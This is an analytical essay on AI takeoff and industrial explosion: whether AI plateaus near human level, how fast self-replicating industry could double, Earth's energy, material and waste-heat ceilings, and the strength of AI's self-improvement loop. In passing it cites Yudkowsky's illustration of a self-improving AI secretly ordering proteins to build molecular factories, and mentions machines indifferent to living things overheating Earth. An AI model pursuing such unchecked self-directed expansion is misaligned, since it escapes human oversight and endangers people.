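# Human-level plateau or superhuman industry: how the course of AI takeoff sets the date when industry could cover a planet

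## The two views of AI takeoff and why they give different dates

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to whatever level it eventually reaches, and the effect of that rise on the economy. People who study it disagree about how far AI will surpass human ability and how much the extra ability would matter to mines, factories and power stations. They therefore give different dates for when industry could reach planetary scale, meaning that it uses a substantial share of a planet's sunlight or land.

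One camp expects AI to stall near the level of the best human thinkers. Industry would then grow by copying machines and factories that engineers already know how to build. The other camp expects AI that thinks vastly better than anyone alive and invents industrial technology that copies itself far faster. For the slower case, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with decades today. At the fast end, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives doubling times of days or weeks.

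Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do the cognitive work that humans do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. The cost matters because a machine that matched an engineer at a hundred times the salary would replace almost nobody. Robot control plausibly belongs in the definition. Binder points out that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. On this account, industrial machinery has mainly lacked a competent controller. Forethought still expects machines to take over physical tasks later than desk work, partly because data on physical work is expensive to gather.

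Superhuman AI does better work than the best humans, not just the same work faster or in more copies. The word "superintelligence" is often used for both. In 2023 Carl Shulman, an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that AI would be "wildly super intelligent" just by combining human abilities with enormous training, focus and speed, without assuming huge improvements in quality. Leopold Aschenbrenner's chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, in *Situational Awareness*, makes the stronger prediction that AI systems will be about as far above an adult as an adult is above a child in elementary school.

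A plateau is a long period in which the quality of AI's thinking stays near the level of the best humans. The number of AI copies and their speed may keep rising during a plateau, so AI could still provide a workforce of billions of tireless experts.

"Takeoff" also has narrower meanings. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy defines it as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines it as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's best guess is that this second period would last less than a year.

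### Why labour is the brake

A firm can order another excavator, but it has to hire another driver away from other work, and the total supply of drivers, welders and engineers grows only as fast as population and training allow. As Binder writes, "you cannot manufacture new workers". An extra factory makes nothing without staff, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

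Human-level AI would turn the worker into a manufactured good made of a robot body and some chips. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot runs day and night, doing the work of a person paid $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The economy would take longer than six weeks to double, because robots are made in factories that need machine tools, steel and electricity, and all of these have to double along with the robots. Shulman likewise distinguished financial payback from physical replication.

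Once the loop closes, growth compounds. If a stock of machines can produce its own equal in a year, it doubles in the first year and doubles again in the second. At a constant growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of this kind, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves. Forethought imagines an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The array reproduces as a whole, so no single robot has to build its own copy.

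### Where the debate came from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and he called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that might drive it: AI can improve AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. Training a new model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. A software intelligence explosion would need only better algorithms, so it could happen before any new chip factories were built.

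The economist Robin Hanson left smarter-than-human minds out altogether. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that later authors date variously to 1998 and 2001, took a textbook growth model and let computers fill human jobs. While people still do the work, output in his model grows at the rate

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, since Hanson has prices halving every two years). The weights α, β and γ measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to production, and he sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. The result is 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years. When computers can do the jobs, labour's weight passes from the slowly growing population to the rapidly cheapening machines:

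g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

With the same numbers growth jumps to 45% a year, and world output doubles every 18 months.

That jump depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. Setting p to zero in the second formula brings growth back to about 4.3%, because Hanson conservatively assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. In Binder's calculation, doubling every input doubles output, so growth stays fast even if technology stops improving. Whether copying alone can produce an explosion therefore seems to depend on whether something that nobody can copy, such as ore or land, limits growth early. Binder thinks minerals would not, since mining is only about 1% of output.

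Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objected that an economic speed-up of Hanson's kind is a different thesis from Good's, because nothing in Hanson's model is smarter than a person. Yudkowsky asked how much AI gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking, and he compared that gain to k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile produces. If k is below one, improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, the economy speeds up gradually, a position he tentatively attributes to Hanson. If it is far above one, a single AI improves itself until it can work out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky offered these scenarios as illustrations and granted that the steps from his argument to them were open to dispute, but they contain most of today's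 fast view.

Shulman's 2023 interview combined the two traditions. He began with AI improving its own software and then asked how the gains would reach the physical world. He estimated that the car industry, if converted, could make a billion human-sized robots a year. In the meantime, people would do physical work under AI direction. He thought the number of robots could eventually double in months with roughly familiar technology. Living things copy themselves even faster, but he chose not to base his argument on molecular machines because their feasibility is controversial.

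The Forethought note of May 2025 gave the process its present name and divided it into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and then nanotechnology, in the sense of tiny machines that build objects at the atomic scale. Binder's 2026 work instead examined how much growth is left without new technology or superintelligence.

### Two questions that often get merged

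Yudkowsky's fast scenario claims that AI becomes vastly superhuman and, separately, that vastly superhuman AI yields vastly better industrial technology. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, and much of the confusion about takeoff comes from treating evidence for the first as if it settled the second. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments, keeps the two apart. It lists the economic value of superhuman abilities as an open question, alongside physical bottlenecks in production, and finds explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted. Trammell and Korinek draw a related distinction between automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, and automating research, which lets machines improve themselves. Automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up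 the change but might not bring it about alone.

Four combinations are worth keeping in mind.

In Binder's case, AI plateaus at human level and industry copies known methods, so the doubling time stays roughly constant. It would probably not stay constant forever, because within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and that many researchers would invent new methods even at human level. AI might also move past the plateau, since more industry means more chips and more power to run them. The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a path like this, in which a shortage of computing power slows AI progress and the industrial explosion comes first.

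If AI instead becomes vastly superhuman, and its designs work about as well in practice as in theory, the doubling time shrinks towards the shortest that physics allows. This happens abruptly in Yudkowsky's scenario and more gradually in Forethought's three stages.

Superhuman minds could still be limited by slow experiments. A better mind can choose better tests and need fewer of them, but a component that must survive a year of wear takes a year to test, unless someone finds a reliable shortcut. Forethought allows that some kinds of technology may not speed up until the industrial explosion is under way, because they depend on physical infrastructure for experiments. In that case the early years would look much like the plateau, and it would be hard to tell the two apart by watching only the factories.

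Finally, AI may stall below human level, and then there is no industrial explosion. Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit the total, so freezing the set of automated tasks sharply slows productivity growth. Binder calculates that if humans must still do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. In Hanson's model, however, leaving people a permanent 5% share only lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27, because machines can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of everything else. Where nothing can substitute for the human work, the weak-link picture looks more realistic, and output stops growing at the multiple that the remaining workers can support.

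### The timing formula

The three combinations that do produce an explosion share one sum:

date of planetary scale = date of human-level AI + time to build the first self-reproducing industry + number of doublings × doubling time

The middle term exists because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots or machine tools. In Binder's model of the build-out, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, energy production takes about four years to double and about half as long to double again.

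The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of how much industry has to grow. Shulman puts humanity's present energy use at less than a thousandth of what the Earth's heat budget would permit, and a 1,000-fold increase takes about ten doublings. A smaller seed industry is quicker to build but has to double more times. One that starts at a thousandth the size of today's economy needs about ten more doublings than one that starts at today's size.

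The two camps disagree mainly about the doubling time. If the first doubling takes one year and technology stays fixed, every later doubling also takes a year. Based on how costs have fallen with cumulative production in other industries, Forethought estimates that robot numbers would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The table uses both ends of that range, with each doubling shorter than the last by a constant proportion.

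| Doublings completed | Increase in industry | Years, constant doubling time | Years, growth rate doubles every 5 doublings | Years, growth rate doubles every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000× | 20.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

Each further thousandfold increase takes another ten years if the doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time shrinks, almost all the time passes during the early doublings, so a larger target barely delays the date. The last column can't be literally right, because its twentieth doubling would take about a minute. The doubling time must have some minimum. One candidate is the time a power source takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it, which *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* treats as a cap on growth.

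Late breakthroughs still save a lot of time. Suppose industry needs ten doublings and at first doubles once a year. If superhuman AI waits three years for the results of its experiments and then cuts the doubling time to a week, the remaining seven doublings take seven weeks. All ten then take a little over three years instead of ten.

The formula also limits how far apart the two camps' dates can be. If known methods would double industry ten times in ten years, even a technology that copied itself instantly could bring the date forward by at most ten years, plus any time it saved on building the first industry. Binder remarks that no one knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That 20-year uncertainty shifts both camps' dates together, and it is twice the ten-year gap between them in this example.

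## How much industry Earth could hold

The number of doublings in the timing formula depends on how much industry a planet has room for, which forecasters have to estimate. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots, some 30 doublings above today's number. Binder's figures for a planet with solar panels on all its land imply only 8.4 doublings. The two estimates describe nearly the same amount of industry, despite the large difference in doublings.

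### Thirty doublings or eight

Davidson and Hadshar start from the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. They suppose that 5% of it powers humanoid robots and that each robot needs 100 watts, as a human body does. That is enough for 10¹⁴ robots, or more than 12,000 per person. By 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 10⁵, even on a generous count that included companion robots. Reaching 10¹⁴ would require a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings.

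Binder measures power instead. His proposed solar film would deliver about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, averaged over day and night. Over all the Earth's land, that comes to about 6 petawatts (PW), or 6,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). His present-day case is 18 TW, so power would have to grow about 333-fold, or 8.4 doublings.

The end points are close together. Five per cent of sunlight is 10 PW, which is less than twice Binder's figure and only 9.1 doublings above the 18 TW the world uses now. The robot count goes through about 21 more doublings because it starts at 100,000 robots drawing 100 watts each, or 10 megawatts in total, which is less than a millionth of the world's current power use.

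Much of that gap could close before any robot helped build another. If car makers converted their plants and built a billion robots in a year, as Shulman thought possible, the 30 doublings would shrink to about 17. The steelworks and power stations already exist. The energy count therefore seems the better guide to when industry could reach planetary scale, unless the first self-reproducing industry starts out small and separate from the rest of the economy.

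The number of doublings assumed also affects how much industry speeds up. In Davidson and Hadshar's middle case, the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of robot numbers. Over 30 doublings, growth becomes about 1,000 times faster, and a doubling time of one year falls to a few hours. Over 8.4 doublings, growth becomes only seven times faster, so industry would still need seven or eight weeks to double when it ran out of land. The higher number may suit robots, which manufacturers have barely begun to mass-produce, but it suits steel and electricity less well because their makers have had more than a century of practice. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in other kinds of equipment could slow the whole system.

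Binder's 6 PW is a generous figure for what land could supply. It assumes that the film covers all farms, forests and Antarctica, and that every square metre yields as much as a sunny site. Davidson and Hadshar's 10 PW would require covering about half the planet's surface, including sea, with the same film. But even large changes in the target only slightly change the number of doublings needed to reach it. Covering a tenth of the land would still give 600 TW, about five doublings above today's level.

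### Running short of materials

Binder compares the amount of each element his solar power system needs, including its cables and batteries, with world reserves, the deposits miners could profitably work now. Dividing an element's reserves by the amount needed per terawatt gives the power level at which that element would run out.

| Element | Needed for 6 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
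|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | about 70 TW |
| Tin | 73.9 | 6.0 | about 480 TW |
| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | about 540 TW |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | about 1.1 PW |

Cesium and iodine reserves would run out by the time power had doubled twice from today's level. Seawater holds far more iodine than the system needs, though extracting it would cost more. Cesium is harder to find, but only the film's light-absorbing layer uses it, and Binder expects that engineers could design a layer without it.

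Tin becomes scarce somewhere below 1 PW. Titanium dioxide could replace tin oxide in the layers that carry electrons out of the solar cell. Replacing tin in the absorber would be harder and might require a different absorber. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so factories that ran only in daylight would need little of it.

Binder's own quantities suggest that copper would become a constraint before panels cover most of the land, which is earlier than he writes. Known copper resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, come to 1,500 million tonnes, enough for about 1.7 PW, or a little over a quarter of the land. A shortage would probably force a redesign without stopping growth, because the copper goes mainly into cables and the windings of power converters, where thicker aluminium wire could do the same job. Power companies already use aluminium for nearly all long-distance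 lines.

The table covers only the power system, and robots, mills and chip factories would need additional metal. The film is also meant to last only a year, so industry would have to recycle these quantities or mine them again annually.

Davidson and Hadshar are less worried about materials. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth in the past, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. They add that the human body shows a capable machine can consist of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This is a good argument that materials don't set the final ceiling. It is weaker as an argument about speed, because if power doubled every year, only three years would separate the cesium shortage from the tin shortage. Each substitute would have to be ready for mass production almost as soon as the shortage appeared. (Ore depletion during the first few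 doublings is a separate problem, which belongs with the growth rate of today's industry.)

### Why energy use heats the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Sunlight warms the planet whether or not anyone uses it, but a fission or fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so its whole output, including the electricity, is extra heat.

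Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much warming follows. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds Q watts per square metre, the new temperature is therefore

T = T₀ × (1 + Q / 238)^(1/4)

where T₀ is the present average of about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Today Q is about 0.04, which is tiny next to the 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

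If fusion plants supplied Binder's 6 PW, they would add 11.8 watts of heat per square metre over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, equal to 4.9% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Because the heat a planet radiates scales with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, that temperature would rise by about 1.2%, or 3.5°C.

The true warming is probably more than 3.5 kelvin. When Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations for heavily industrialised regions, the formula gave 0.36 kelvin and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. Scaling up 3.5 kelvin in proportion gives four or five kelvin. The formula also ignores changes in the atmosphere as the planet warms, so they regard its results as underestimates.

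The formula gives the amount of fission or fusion power that would reach each of three danger levels taken from earlier research.

| Warming | Added power | Multiple of today's 18 TW | Doublings from today | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 10 PW | 580 | 9.2 | Global collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is rapid |
| 12 K | 22 PW | 1,200 | 10.2 | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
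| 42 K | 88 PW | 4,900 | 12.3 | Loss of much of the planet's liquid water |

Shulman thought the Earth's heat budget would permit a thousandfold increase, which falls between the first two rows, at about 10 kelvin of warming. If the power came from fusion, that would be a disaster for most living things.

Solar power avoids part of the problem, since sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But a good panel is dark, so it absorbs light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat by multiplying the incoming sunlight by the share of the planet under panels and by the drop in reflectivity. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. If perfectly black panels covered all the land, the extra heat would be about 30 watts per square metre, and the planet would warm by 8.6 kelvin.

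That is more than twice the warming from 6 PW of fusion. Their conclusion that solar power heats the planet less assumes panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful power. Binder's film turns about a fifth of it into electricity, so it has to absorb about five times as much light for the same output.

The figure of 8.6 kelvin is probably too high, because clouds do much of the Earth's reflecting and panels on the ground don't darken clouds. If 200 watts per square metre reach the ground, and bare ground reflects 20% of this while panels reflect 5%, covering all the land would warm the planet by about 2.6 kelvin. Panels would add the most heat over pale desert and little over the sea, which is already dark.

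### The claim of a lethal limit within 30 years

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, Naudé (2026) argues that superintelligent AI could bring growth to a lethal heat limit, the point at which the oceans boil, about 26 to 30 years after the AI is invented. He calculates that reaching this limit would take 220 PW of waste heat, about 12,200 times today's energy use. He assumes that AI raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast.

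Naudé multiplies 35% by nine-tenths but writes the product as 35% instead of 31.5%. This error produces the figure of 26 years. The correct rate gives 30 years, which he also reports.

He recognises that Earth would become lethal long before the oceans boiled. On the same assumptions, the planet would warm by 6 kelvin after about 20 years and by 12 kelvin after 22 or 23. His 31.5% growth rate, which doubles energy use every 2.2 years, isn't extreme in this debate. Binder expects faster growth from human-level AI using known methods. If energy use doubled every year, warming would pass 12 kelvin in a little over a decade.

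The calculation applies only under conditions that may not hold. The 220 PW is more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so solar panels on the ground could never supply it. Most of it would have to come from fission, fusion or power sent down from space. Binder doubts that nuclear power could grow fast enough to drive an industrial explosion, because large plants take too long to build. Growth would also have to continue at full speed while the planet became unliveable, with nobody stopping it or moving industry elsewhere.

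Naudé builds on a calculation in *Limits to economic growth*, in which the physicist Murphy extended the historical 2.3% annual growth in energy use and found that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy used the result to show that such growth has to end, and wrote that his extrapolation was "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction". The 30-year figure should likewise be read as a limit on how long energy use on Earth could grow at the rate it assumes. It is poor evidence that waste heat would kill anyone.

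### Growing past the ceiling

Reflecting more sunlight would raise the limit. Fusion plants producing 6 PW would cause no net warming if mirrors or bright particles kept out another 5% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. At the extreme, a planet that absorbed no sunlight could release about 121 PW of industrial heat at today's average temperature. It would be dark, without farms or forests, and its heat output would still be only 12.7 doublings above the present level. Machines that no longer cared about living things could let the Earth grow hotter, but even Naudé's scenario of boiling oceans is less than one doubling beyond that.

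Industry could also get more out of each watt. Today's 18 TW is mostly fuel, and according to Balbi and Lingam, at least half of the energy people use typically escapes as waste heat. Binder's 6 PW is electricity, so useful power could grow by roughly one doubling more than his 8.4 doublings. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) describes an old dispute over how far such gains can go. One side holds that finite resources constrain growth, and the other that better productivity and substitutes can relax the constraint.

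The energy efficiency of physical work has little room to improve. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses, which is about three doublings at the very most. Computing has far more room, since today's chips use vastly more energy per operation than the physical minimum. A planet at its energy limit could therefore keep increasing its computation long after its physical production had stopped growing.

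Growth in energy use beyond these limits would have to happen in space. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, and it would eventually create pressure to move industry off the planet. Collecting sunlight in orbit and sending the power down wouldn't help, because that energy would heat the Earth as fusion does. The factories and computers would have to move, along with the mines that supplied them, and only finished goods and data would be sent back.

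The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts, so industry spread around the Sun would have room for roughly 31 more doublings.

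## Whether AI capability stops near the human level

Both camps can accept these limits on the size of industry, but they disagree about how fast industry would reach them, partly because they differ on whether AI keeps improving once it matches human researchers. Chip factories take years to build, so rapid improvement at that point would have to come mainly from software. In this debate, software means everything that makes AI better without more or better chips, including training algorithms, training data and ways to get more out of a finished model.

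### How AI could improve its own software

Researchers at AI companies look for ways to train a better model on the same chips. They propose a change, test it on small models and build whatever works into the next large one. Once AI can do all of this, each new model can do the research for the next one. Some discoveries reduce the computation needed to run AI, so the next round of research can use more copies on the same chips. Others make training more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable model to do that research.

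The workforce of AI researchers could be enormous from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

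Extra researchers speed up progress, but they also use up the easy improvements. The parameter r measures the net effect as the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose software becomes twice as good, so that the same chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, the doubled effort more than doubles software quality again, and the next doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the feedback loop weakens.

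Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, given that they sometimes duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When AI does all the research, E grows in step with A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, and r is λ/β.

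The table sets β at 1 and starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves the efficiency of AI training.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 24 months | about 9 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | about 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | about 17 months |

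An r of 1.4 is close to the case that Chan and colleagues work out from historical data. By the end of that case, software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The starting pace is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of yearly improvement in AI software as a whole that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, while the table assumes a little over sixfold. With r at 1.4, the ninth doubling would end between 14 and 25 months after the start across that range.

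Nine doublings multiply software quality by about 500, which is also a smaller gain in ability than the speed-up might suggest. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) produces a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first 17 months would therefore bring slightly less than one such jump, and larger gains would come later if the loop continued.

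The table leaves out any immediate speed-up when AI takes over research. Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI researchers could immediately make progress much faster, even if r were below 1, though progress would then slow.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the onset of self-amplifying progress by a reproduction number, much like the k that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors, rather than by a particular level of intelligence such as the human level. The self-improvement loop could begin to accelerate while people still do some of the research, or fail to accelerate even after AI does all of it.

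### How strong the loop is

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Davidson and colleagues use a value of 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and think there is about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself.

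There is good reason to think these figures are too high, because they come from years in which AI companies added chips as fast as they added staff. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer has a great deal of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available chips cap the gains from better algorithms. Capability would then stop improving soon after the number of chips stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

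They also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit vast numbers of chips because they expected to have that many. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for other kinds of algorithms.

A rougher calculation also points to a lower value. On a steady path, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. Their inputs include chips for experiments, so adding researchers without adding chips would presumably achieve less. But if algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate they collect, the same calculation gives a return of about 2. The result depends heavily on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which nobody outside the AI companies can measure well.

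Accounting for other omissions would raise r. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of software tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Overall, the evidence puts r around 1, but it is too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1.

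The loop must eventually run into physical limits, but those seem far off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10¹³ before reaching them. That is 43 doublings, or about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip designs could add roughly two more jumps. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but even if the software figure were a million times too high, there would still be room for two jumps from software alone. A plateau near human level would therefore need some other cause.

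AI progress might still accelerate even if the software loop is weak. Davidson and colleagues raise their odds of acceleration from about 50% to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if AI and robots build the chip factories too. Their estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. On these odds, the expansion of industry could well end a plateau.

### The case for a plateau

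Dependence on human data is the most direct reason to expect AI to stall near human ability in particular. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, and a system that only imitates people has no obvious way to surpass them. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system better than they are.

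Developers have partly escaped this problem in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a task many times, a computer checks which attempts succeed, and the model learns from those, so no person has to supply the answer. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Experiments in biology take longer, cost more and give noisier results.

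AI might therefore become superhuman very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities, so an AI could improve rapidly at programming and optimisation while staying near human level in work where success is hard to check. To someone forecasting industrial growth, that would look like a plateau even if r were well above 1.

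AI has already surpassed the best human results on some problems where a computer can check the answer. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. AI therefore helped speed up AI development, but a 1% gain is far short of an intelligence explosion.

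Another argument is that the best people already perform some tasks about as well as anything could. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give the example of forecasting political events such as elections, where chance limits every forecaster. They are probably right about some tasks, but each kind of work needs separate evidence. Engineers can often calculate how far a design falls short of the physical limit, and for AI software the gap appears to be huge.

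Choosing which experiment to run may be a harder case, because even an excellent researcher can't know the result in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of such decisions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That is a useful advantage, but it doesn't show whether much more improvement is possible.

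### Scarce chips and harder ideas

Twenty million AI researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use for experiments today. Each would get several thousand times less computing power than a human researcher does now. This could slow progress badly, because experiments already take up most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

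Whether software alone can produce an explosion depends mostly on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the leading models. If they must, the limited data suggest that it can't. More efficient algorithms wouldn't change this by themselves, because they improve experiments and final training runs by the same factor. If small experiments can predict how large models will behave, computing power limits progress much less. Researchers already make some such predictions, and AI might find better ways to make them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap and informative survey that would ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both.

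Ideas also get harder to find. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining a steady rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, treats this as a major reason to doubt that self-improving AI would far surpass people. But the estimates of r already include this effect. An r above 1 means that the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Thorstad's objection would hold only if the difficulty rose faster in future than it has so far.

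AI capability could stop near the human level if AI has mostly found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, and note that several prominent researchers think the agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit. Progress might then come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. The spurt would end after one doubling of training efficiency unless AI learned to improve the other process as well.

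Tasks that only people can do could have the same effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In theoretical work, Davidson and other economists find that an explosion is still possible in principle if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or for how long.

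At an r of 1.4, the ninth doubling in the table takes two weeks, but a training run takes about three months. Progress at that speed would have to come from repeated improvements to an existing model, or from training methods efficient enough to shorten the runs. The seventeen months in the table are therefore better read as the time needed if nothing slows progress than as a forecast.

Chip shortages, slow training and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could stop AI short of human level, or slow it only after it had far surpassed the best people. They therefore give no specific reason to expect a stall at human level. The case for a plateau there is stronger for work that AI can learn only from human examples than for AI capability in general.

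### AI research at the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-level scale. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach the top level, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured.

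The increase is striking, but the index has serious weaknesses as evidence. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's own work carries risks. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

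OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth paying for, but the chart doesn't show how much faster the company's models improve as a result.

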